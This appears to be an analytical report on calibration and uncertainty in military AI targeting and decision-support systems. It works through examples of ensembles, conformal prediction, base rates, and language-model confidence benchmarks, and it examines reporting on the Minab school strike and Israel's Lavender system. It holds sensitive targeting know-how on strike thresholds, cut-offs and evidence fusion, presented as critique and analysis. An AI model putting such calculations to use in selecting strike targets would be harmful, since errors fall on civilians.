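Shaya also examined gaps in the training data. When most vehicle types had training images taken at the test angle and a few did not, the network recognised 9.0% of the missing types, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images. It mostly mislabelled them as types it had seen at that angle. Filling part of a target library can make the system worse at recognising the targets still missing from it.

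Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* (2021) describes a US Army project to help networks estimate how certain their outputs are, even after an enemy has destroyed some sensors or fed others bad data. The article gives no measurements.

### Ensembles and conformal prediction

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately from different random starting points. The system averages their scores, so if five networks score a label at 95%, 90%, 88%, 70% and 52%, the ensemble's score is 79%. The networks usually agree on familiar images and may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average. In detection, a miss can count as a score of zero. If three networks then detect a launcher at 90% and two miss it, the ensemble's score is 54%.

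Averaging guarantees that the ensemble's Brier score is no worse than the average of its members' Brier scores on any data, but it does not guarantee calibration. The method relies on the members making different mistakes. If all five have learned to mistake the same decoy for a launcher, the ensemble will make the same mistake with as much confidence as they do.

Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion. Ensembles had the lowest calibration error when the distortion was strong, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Lehmann and colleagues had less success. For one of their networks, an ensemble reduced the calibration error by 0.026 at the middle level of cloud but increased it by 0.027 at the heaviest. Their ensembles shared one pretrained network and differed only in the final layer, so their predictions probably differed too little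 to help much. Fully separate networks should do better, but they need several times as much computation to train and run, which matters on a drone with a small computer.

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels and controls how often the set contains the correct one. Suppose developers have 99 labelled images that the network did not train on, and they want the sets to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. For each image, they subtract the correct label's score from 1, so a large result means the network gave that label a low score. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that result is 0.80, the set for a new image includes every label with a score of at least 20%. The image in the first example, with a launcher score of 92%, gets the set "launcher". Another image, with scores of 55% for launcher,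 35% for lorry and 10% for bus, gets "launcher or lorry".

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, the set contains the right label. This guarantee holds even if the network's scores are badly calibrated, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the new image and the 99 old ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. Moving to a new theatre breaks that condition, and so does an enemy who chooses what the camera sees.

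The guarantee is also an average over all images. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a system could leave "launcher" out of every set and still be right 99% of the time. Developers can apply the method to launchers separately, but a useful 99% guarantee then needs at least 99 verified images of launchers. An answer such as "launcher or lorry" gives the operator a clear reason to look again, but it does not show which label is more likely.

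### When targets are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when its targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It produces 95 true alerts and 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 false ones, so only 95 of the 293 alerts, or 32%, are correct.

If π is the share of vehicles that are launchers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

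P(launcher | alert) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

With d = 95% and f = 2%, the result depends heavily on how common launchers are:

| Launchers among all vehicles | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |

A developer who tests the detector on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles will find that 98% of its alerts are correct, and could calibrate its scores to that test. Those scores would be far too high on a road where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, even if the detector distinguished the two equally well there. The developer can correct the scores with the formula if π is known. In war, π is an intelligence estimate, and it can change overnight when a unit moves.

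An alert that is right 32% of the time can still be useful. That rate is far below the threshold for a strike when hitting the wrong vehicle is the worse mistake, but the detector has narrowed 10,000 vehicles to 293 to check. If a second sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 true alerts and four of the 198 false ones, so about 96% of the confirmed alerts will be correct. A second algorithm analyzing the same picture would add much less, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

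War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* imagines a soldier whose drone reports that three approaching men have a 59% chance of being hostile. The article treats that number as a true probability, meaning that 59 of every 100 such groups would be hostile, and argues for teaching soldiers to reason with it. The training would help only if the number were calibrated for the place where the soldier is. If developers calibrated the model on data in which half the groups were hostile, but only one group in 20 is hostile where the soldier is, the same evidence would put the probability at about 7%.

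### Confidence in language-model output

A language model has no fixed list of possible answers, so developers must choose what to measure. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between estimates based on the probabilities of tokens (words or parts of words), on agreement across repeated answers, and on statements of confidence in the model's output.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of an exact sentence. Twenty tokens at 95% each give 36%, and a longer sentence would usually score lower even if equally true. Different wordings of the same fact also split the probability. Developers can avoid both problems by asking for a very short answer, for example by asking the model whether its claim is true and reading the probability of the token "True".

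Another method has the model rate its confidence in its own answer with a digit, then averages the digits it might write, weighted by their probabilities. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 95%. If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 10%, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 88%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this method had a Brier score of 0.312 on questions outside the training distribution, worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Extra training in calibration reduced the score to 0.228. Commercial suppliers often withhold token probabilities, so a military customer may be unable to use methods that depend on them.

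Any supplier's model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, but the answers from small models carry little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models are often overconfident too, and *Position* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning, further training that rewards a model for preferred answers, made calibration worse.

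The best large models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a confidence for each answer. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. A single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so these differences partly reflect how much each model knew.

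Another way to produce a confidence score without access to the model's internal numbers is to ask the same question many times and report how often the most common answer appears. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each question per run. On the science questions, the largest model tested, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model from the same family was less consistent but about as accurate. Models from different companies also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so a second supplier's model provides only a partly independent check.

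Ding compared the methods directly on 50 of the science questions, using the smaller model. The calibration error was 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for the probability of "True". With so few questions, and usable stated confidence for only 39 of them, the differences are too small to show which method is best. Combining the methods gave an error of 0.13, which is promising but needs a larger test.

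Distribution shift also worsens the calibration of language models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested a method that combined voting with stated confidence, giving the most common answer the average confidence of the attempts that produced it. The calibration error was 0.18 on questions like those in training and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these errors to 0.10 and 0.18, so the corrected model was about as poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as the uncorrected model had been on familiar ones.

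All these experiments used questions with known, mostly short answers, but a staff officer may want to know whether a summary of last night's reports is reliable. The system could break the summary into separate claims and estimate confidence in each. However, if one of the reports wrongly places a battalion north of the river, the model may repeat the error in all 50 versions of the summary. Agreement on that claim would be perfect even though the claim is false, because agreement measures only how consistently the model summarizes its sources.

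### How many trials a test needs

If a system's true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives e ≈ 3/n. A tester who sees no errors in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 2%, the tester needs about 150 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the same claim needs about 236 trials in total.

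The system must also be considerably better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true error rate of 1%, half the permitted maximum, would have only a 22% chance of completing 150 trials without a mistake.

The result applies only to the conditions tested. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three sensors make 60 combinations, which at 150 trials each would require 9,000 trials without an error. Testers can reduce the number by assuming that some combinations behave alike, but Shaya's results for new scenes show that this assumption can be risky. The trials must also be independent. Shaya notes that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. Consecutive video frames are too, so 150 frames of one parked launcher are closer to one trial than to 150.

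Checking a confidence score takes more data than checking a low error rate. To confirm, within three percentage points, that detections scored at 90% are correct 90% of the time, a tester needs about 385 of them. The same precision for scores of 50% takes about 1,070, because outcomes vary most when right and wrong are equally likely. Rare targets require still more data. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the detector in the earlier example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%, instead of 2%, for nine in ten of its alerts to be correct. To demonstrate that rate, a tester would have to run the detector on about 2,800 vehicles that are not launchers in each set of conditions and get no false alarms.

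## Data age, sources, test conditions and assumptions behind an output

A calibrated confidence score applies only to the task developers built the model for, and it reflects only the data the model received. Suppose a well-calibrated detector labels a vehicle in a satellite image "missile launcher, 92%". The score applies to the moment the satellite took the image, but a commander deciding whether to strike wants to know whether a launcher is there now.

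The probability that an image showed a launcher can differ greatly from the probability that the launcher is still there. If launchers in the area move at random times, on average once every six hours, the chance that one is still in place t hours after the image was taken is e^(−t/6). After nine and a half hours that is 21%. If the chance that the image showed a launcher is 92%, the chance that it did and that the launcher is still there is 0.92 × 0.21, or about 19%. Better calibration would not help, because the detector has made no error and what the operator lacks is the age of the image.

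A building's use can change while its location stays the same. If 2% of the sites in a target database change function each year and nobody rechecks them, about 82% of the entries (0.98¹⁰) will still be right after ten years. A list of 1,000 sites would then contain about 183 wrong descriptions. Software that matched every building to the correct entry would still give the wrong description for those 183 sites.

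### A record to accompany each output

An operator can notice such problems only if facts about the data travel with the score. A short record could hold them. This one accompanies an invented target nomination, made at 15:40 on 4 May 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Nomination | Vehicle in an open-sided shed at a quarry: "missile launcher, 92%" |
| Source | One satellite radar image; one intercepted radio call, located to within 2 km |
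| Time of collection | Radio call 05:50, image 06:10, both on 4 May |
| Last human verification | Vehicle label: 07:30 on 4 May. Use of the quarry: March 2021 |
| Model version | Detector 4.2, installed 11 April; calibration measured on version 4.1 |
| Tested conditions | Uncovered vehicles in desert and on dry farmland; no tests with sheds or quarries |
| Assumptions | The vehicle has not moved; the radio call came from it; no civilians work at the quarry |
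| Contrary evidence | Drone video at 11:20 showed people loading gravel on to two lorries |

The source field lets a reader judge how much independent evidence there is. The nomination seems to have two sources, but one is a call located only to within 2 km, which could have come from any radio in an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. The time of collection has to be the time of the observation. If a database shows only when an entry was last edited, a spelling correction made yesterday can make an old observation look recent.

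A verification date is useful only with a record of what the person verified. An analyst confirmed the vehicle's label that morning, but nobody has checked the quarry's purpose in five years, and a tick marked "verified" would hide that. The model version matters because a supplier's update can change the scores, so the calibration of version 4.1 is only a guide to version 4.2.

The entry for tested conditions gives the most reason to doubt the 92%. Nobody has measured how often the detector is right about vehicles in sheds, so the number has no established meaning here. The assumptions are what staff believe but have not observed, and writing them down helps staff decide what to check. For instance, a new image would test the first assumption.

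Contrary evidence is the hardest field to fill automatically, since software that searches for targets mostly collects evidence that a target is present. The drone video contradicts the assumption about civilians, though it does not rule out a launcher. An empty field could mean that a search found nothing or that nobody searched, so the record should show which.

Reading 1,000 of these records at two minutes each would take one person about 33 hours. Software can fill in most fields from data it already holds and pick out the entries that need attention, but someone has to keep those data accurate.

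CSET's guidance for commanders groups the questions to ask about a system into scope, data and human-machine interaction. Scope covers whether the system's purpose is clearly defined, because flexible software without defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. Under data, a commander asks whether the training data support the system's conclusions, since deception and sensor placement can skew them. Human-machine interaction covers the staff and software as a single system, in which the staff's habits and expectations affect the result as much as the model does.

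CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system, and that units document both software flaws and users' mistakes. These precautions are sensible, but the question about training data is too narrow for the quarry example, because a well-trained detector can still receive an old image, or its output can appear beside a database entry that has been wrong for years.

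### Detecting untested conditions

The simplest check doesn't need AI. If testers record their results by region, sensor, season and type of target, software can compare each new case with those records and flag a mismatch. It would flag the quarry shed only if the records distinguished covered from uncovered vehicles, and it cannot flag a difference that nobody thought to record, such as a new kind of decoy.

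Other detectors use numbers from inside the network. One kind compares the network's internal description of a new image with its descriptions of the training images, and flags the new image if even the nearest ones are far away. Another looks at the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. The quantity

ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

measures that size. For the launcher image in the previous section it is 4.1, and it falls to −0.9 when every logit is five lower, although the score stays at 92%. Developers choose a cut-off and treat images below it as unfamiliar.

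In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this method on a network they had trained to recognise ten categories of small photographs. They set the cut-off so that the network accepted 95% of familiar images, then tested it on unfamiliar ones, such as textures and house numbers. With a cut-off on the softmax score, the network accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with 33% for a cut-off on the energy score. Further training, with a large collection of unrelated pictures as examples of unfamiliar images, reduced this to about 3%.

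These rates do not carry over to any military detector. The unfamiliar pictures looked very different from the training images. A launcher under snow, or a decoy built to resemble one, looks much more like the training images and so is harder to flag as unfamiliar. Training on unfamiliar examples also helps less when an enemy can prepare something unlike any of them.

Even with the middle figure, a detector would make many errors. If 100 of 1,000 cases lie outside the tested conditions, it would flag 67 of them and miss 33. It would also flag 45 of the 900 cases within those conditions, so about two in five of its warnings would be false alarms.

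A change that affects many cases is easier to detect than a single unusual case. If a cut-off normally flags 5% of images, it should flag about ten in a batch of 200 independent images. Thirty flags would be far more than chance could plausibly explain, so the unit would know that conditions had changed, even if it couldn't tell which of the 200 labels to doubt.

### Abstention and its cost

A system that detects unfamiliar conditions can abstain and refer the case to a person. Referral has a cost too. Let R be the cost of the delay and the analyst's time, and assume that the analyst gets the answer right. With W as the cost of a wrong strike and M as the cost of missing a valid target, referral is the cheapest choice when R is below both (1 − p)W and pM, that is, when

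R/M < p < 1 − R/W.

If W = 50M and R = 0.2M, a strike cell should refer every case with a probability between 20% and 99.6%, which covers nearly all doubtful cases. The quarry would go to an analyst even if its 92% score were reliable. Outside the tested conditions, p is unknown and the formula can't be applied, so no case should skip referral because of its displayed score.

When an air defence crew has 30 seconds to respond, referral may take longer than the missile does to arrive. Abstaining then has the same result as deciding not to fire. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what happens when the system gives no answer. They also have to show the operator that no answer was given, because an operator may take a blank patch of map to mean that nothing is there.

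Frequent abstention reduces the staff savings that made the software attractive. If a system refers 300 of 1,000 cases to analysts and each takes 20 minutes, the unit needs 100 hours of their time. A commander short of analysts has a strong reason to loosen the abstention cut-off or switch it off.

In *Military AI* (2026), Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher on authority in human-machine systems, observes that an 87% score looks the same on the screen whether the case resembles those in the system's tests or is entirely new. He wants every score to come with the range of situations in which it is valid and a statement of whether the present case falls inside that range. He also wants the system's authority to act on its own to shrink automatically and pass to a person when the case falls outside that range or when calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes.

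He argues that a military can write this requirement into a contract and audit it, whereas nobody can audit an instruction to trust a machine appropriately. That is an advantage, but decision support software has no authority to fire, so a buyer would have to decide what to restrict instead. The buyer could let the software nominate and rank targets in tested conditions, and only mark objects for an analyst in untested ones.

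The rule also depends on how well its detector works, and Oktenli offers no test results or miss rates. If the detector missed a third of unfamiliar cases, the system would keep full authority in that third, and operators who knew about the safeguard might trust those outputs more than they would without it. The buyer must also decide who may override the restriction. Without an override, the unit may lose an urgent target, but commanders who have one may use it whenever they are in a hurry. Reports about the strike on a school in Minab suggest that this second danger is serious.

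### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. It reports that two missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Much of the public account rests on unnamed sources, because the officials spoke anonymously and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

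Counts of the dead differ. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 students (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a clinic technician. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to CNN's Zachary Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that all the figures came from the regime (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Since then, Airwars has compiled the names and ages of the dead from open sources. Its summary, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026), gives a toll of more than 100 schoolchildren.

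#### The entry, the note and the warnings

The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the building and the rest of the base at some point from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, and the building acquired three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

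The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the target data to CENTCOM, whose officers then set the coordinates. Accounts of the exact label vary. The Los Angeles Times describes a Revolutionary Guard facility, while Newser, summarising The Washington Post, reports that the building was listed as a factory and that staff may have confused it with a nearby arms depot.

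An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated that database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier report in the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The contrary evidence therefore existed for about seven years where the people choosing targets were unlikely to see it.

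If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders bypassed general warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date (Cohen). The platform for developing targets contained these alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. It is unclear whether any alert singled out the school in Minab.

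The alerts amounted to a crude version of the verification field in the quarry's record, and they did not stop the strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If rechecking one target takes two hours, rechecking 1,000 would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour day. That is a lot of work, but the school's entry was years out of date, and because the school was a fixed building, a delay carried much less risk of losing the target than it would with a mobile launcher.

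Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years, partly by using teams that advise on the civilian surroundings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced CENTCOM's team from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the Minab site. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts, or whether CENTCOM used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

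#### What is known about AI's part

Maven still listed the school's site under its old classification, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

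In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human failings. By autumn, Bloomberg was reporting that investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the contributing factors. Both accounts can be true, because software can pass on a human error that other people assume it has checked for.

No public evidence establishes that a model identified the school as a military site, that anyone saw a confidence score for it, or how Maven came to recommend it. The Decoder repeats a claim that Anthropic's language model Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account connects Claude to the choice of the school.

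A well-calibrated score would probably not have prevented the strike. A model used to check whether the coordinates matched the building in the database could have justifiably given the match a high confidence score. A detector of unfamiliar images might not have flagged the image either, since it could have been an ordinary photograph of an ordinary building. The useful check would have been to compare the database entry with newer images and the analyst's note.

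Such errors happened before AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to propose a target it believed was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. In the Minab case, some staff seem to have made a similar assumption about software.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies, but there is no public figure for how many it misses.

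#### The unpublished investigation

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside CENTCOM would lead the investigation. The general submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, Cohen reports, but by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the deeper intelligence review that DIA almost always carries out after a noteworthy strike. One US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned in interviews, although that information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

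In a letter of 13 July, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators asked for the complete findings by 20 July, along with an unclassified version for the public. In September, United Nations investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

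By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, though others had for months described it as nearly complete. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but this would have little effect while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished. The election passed without any reported release.

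### Plans and forecasts of enemy behaviour

Forecasts of what an enemy will do next week cannot be checked against a recent photograph, as the Minab entry could have been, and they seldom have a measured success rate.

Suppose software drafts a plan to cross a river at dawn and gives it a 70% chance of success. Parts of the plan rest on measurements from exercises, like how long engineers take to build the bridge and how much fuel the vehicles burn. Other parts are guesses about the enemy, such as that a reserve brigade will stay in the north for 12 hours. If the plan depends on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That figure is no more reliable than the five estimates behind it, which are judgements.

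The list of assumptions is more useful to the commander than the 70% because it shows what to watch. For each assumption, the plan can give the basis, a sign that it has failed and the consequence. For example, the plan may assume that the brigade will stay put because it has not moved for three weeks. Fuel lorries arriving at its camp would suggest that it is about to move. If it does, the troops on the far bank may face twice the force they expected. Knowing this, the commander can send a drone to watch the camp and set a deadline for calling off the crossing.

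Some forecasts can be scored. A system that predicts every day whether artillery will fire in each of 20 sectors produces 600 results in a 30-day month, enough for a rough check of its calibration, although results from neighbouring days and sectors are not independent. But the forecasts can change the outcomes. If the system predicts an attack on a bridge and the commander reinforces it, the enemy may attack elsewhere. The forecast then counts as a miss, even though it may have been right when the system made it.

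CSET suggests that traditional intelligence methods may be more valuable where data on combat are limited, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the circumstances.

Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who writes on military ethics, argues that reliability is the wrong standard for outputs such as a plan for a river crossing. Reliability is a rate of success over repeated cases, and a crossing against a particular enemy happens once. A commander who demanded a proven success rate would have to reject every such plan, including those from a human staff. But a commander can examine beforehand whether the evidence and assumptions support the conclusion.

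Reliability still matters for the measurable parts. If the bridging estimates have been wrong in half of past exercises, the commander should know. A persuasive explanation, which a language model may have invented, cannot replace a track record. CSET warns that these models can also make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. When a model writes that the brigade will stay because it lacks fuel, a staff officer still has to find the report of the fuel shortage and its date.

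## How uncertainty is lost between the model and the commander

A commander rarely sees a detector's output directly. Software and staff handle it first, and information can be lost at each step. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists stages of work on a target that include identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving, and notes that militaries could use decision support software in all of them. The table follows a hypothetical report of a missile launcher.

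| Step | What it passes on | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A radar image of a crossroads | The fact that a ridge hid part of the area |
| Detector | "Launcher, 69%" | The next most likely label, "crane lorry, 25%" |
| Fusion | One symbol, "launcher, 95%" | The fact that both reports behind it used the same image |
| Ranking | Fourth place on a list of 40 | Whether the label is sure or the target merely valuable |
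| Summary | "A launcher is at the crossroads" | The word "probably" |
| Briefing | "Three launchers are north of the river" | The chance that at least one is something else |

Most of these omissions are sensible on their own, since a commander considering 40 targets does not want every possible label for each. But the people at the next step often can't tell what is missing. If each of the three launchers in the briefing is 95% likely to be real and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are real is 86%. If the right figure for each is 69%, that chance is 33%.

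### Chains of inferences

Suppose the staff conclude that a launcher will fire on a port tonight. They have inferred that a vehicle is a launcher, that it belongs to a certain brigade, that the brigade has missiles, that an intercepted order was meant for that brigade, and that the order names the port. The conclusion depends on all five inferences, so if each is 90% likely and they are independent, the conclusion is only 59% likely.

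If an assessment depends on five successive inferences, each 90% likely to be correct given the ones before it, the probability that all five are correct is about 59%. That figure is lost when each analyst records a conclusion as a fact and the next analyst starts from it. The final report then shows 90%, which is the probability of the last inference alone.

Treating the five errors as independent is an assumption. If they never occur together, the chances of error add up to 50% and the conclusion is 50% likely. If they always occur together, perhaps because all five inferences rest on one informant, the conclusion is 90% likely. Staff who don't know how the errors are related can say only that the probability lies between 50% and 90%.

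The calculation is different again when the five inferences are alternatives. If any one of five independent signs would prove that an attack is coming, and each is 90% likely to be genuine, the probability of an attack is above 99.99%. A list of five statements marked 90% could describe either case, so the record has to show how the conclusion depends on them.

### Counting one report twice

Fusion can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a vehicle at the crossroads has a 20% chance of being a launcher before any report arrives, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A detector flags 90% of launchers and 10% of other vehicles, so its report is nine times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher (a likelihood ratio of 9). Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%.

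An analyst then looks at the same image and files a second report. If the software treats this report as new evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 20.25 to 1 and the probability to 95%. A third copy would raise the probability to 99.5%. If a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a missed target, the threshold for striking is 91%, so the second report changes the decision from holding fire to striking. At the correct probability of 69%, the average loss from striking is more than four times the loss from holding fire.

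The analyst's report may still add some evidence. If analysts confirm 95% of the detector's correct detections and 60% of its false ones, the likelihood ratio for the analyst's report is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the probability that the detection is correct rises to 78%. To use this calculation, developers have to measure how often analysts confirm false detections.

Duplicates are hard to spot on a network. A brigade may send its estimate to a neighbouring unit, which merges it with other data and sends the result back, so the brigade appears to have outside confirmation. Coalitions make this more likely. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes operations in which different partners own the AI services, and the services an analyst can reach change with location and the state of the network.

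The exact way to prevent double counting is to give every observation an identifier and count it once. When units exchange only merged estimates, software that has kept a record of earlier exchanges can sometimes remove the information they already share. Without such a record, it can use a cautious rule such as covariance intersection, which gives the estimates weights that add up to 1. Applying the same idea to the two reports, with equal weights, gives a combined likelihood ratio of 9^½ × 9^½ = 9, so the probability stays at 69% whether or not the second report is a duplicate.

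The cautious rule also leaves the estimate at 69% when the second report came from a separate sensor and the right answer was 95%. Averaging two independent position fixes, each with a standard error of 100 metres, reduces the standard error to about 71 metres, but under the cautious rule the stated error stays at 100 metres. An air defence crew using the rule might wait for more evidence about a missile that two sensors had already confirmed.

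### Cut-offs as hidden decisions

A cut-off turns a score into a yes or a no. Suppose a system scores 4,000 vehicles with perfect calibration: 1,000 at 95%, 1,000 at 80% and 2,000 at 60%. Lowering the cut-off adds both vehicles and mistakes to the target list.

| Cut-off | Vehicles listed | Wrong | Wrong in the whole list | Wrong among vehicles just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
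| 75% | 2,000 | 250 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,050 | 26% | 40% |

If the system shows only a list of vehicles, without confidence scores, a vehicle scored at 60% looks the same as one at 95%. The error rate for the whole list also understates the risk of lowering the cut-off, because it averages the doubtful cases with the more certain ones.

If nominations led directly to strikes, each cut-off would imply a judgement about harm. Under the cost rule, a cut-off of 90% would imply that a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a missed target, 75% that it does three times as much, and 50% that the two are equally harmful. A technician who set the cut-off at 50% to produce a longer list would be making that last judgement for the commander, though few commanders would defend it openly.

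### Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system for finding suspected militants in Gaza, reportedly uses this kind of cut-off. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that Lavender scores residents on their suspected membership of an armed group, and that officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. It probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which software learns the characteristics of people the military already suspects and looks for those characteristics in the rest of the population. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says the system converts a person's statistical likeness to known militants into a score from 1 to 100.

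No public check shows whether a score of 80 on this scale means an 80% probability of membership. The war could also have made the scores less reliable, because the reported signs of membership include frequent changes of phone and address, which became common among civilians once the bombing displaced them.

#### The reported error rate

The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then gave general approval to use the system's lists.

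The 90% accuracy figure applied to the threshold in force when staff took the sample. A senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked, 37,000 at its peak, depended on where staff set the threshold. If the 90% figure had held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. A lower threshold would normally increase the share marked wrongly.

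The 90% figure also depends on who counts as a member. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, so a check with an equally loose definition could have counted some civilians as correct identifications. The figure also did not cover whether a phone still belonged to the suspect or whether he was at home when the bomb fell. If the inferences about the phone and his location were also each 90% likely to be right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three inferences were right would be 73%.

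According to these officers, the only required check on a junior suspect's identity was confirming that the person was male, which took about 20 seconds. Suppose ten of every 100 people are marked by mistake, and two of those ten are women. The check removes the two women but leaves eight errors among 98 people, because it cannot catch men who were wrongly marked, such as a policeman the system has mistaken for a fighter.

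#### The denial and later reporting

In the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

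The first claim is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or a system built on the same technology. According to +972 Magazine, he said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The presentation does not show how staff used the tool after October 2023. The directive on independent examination may have existed without everyone following it.

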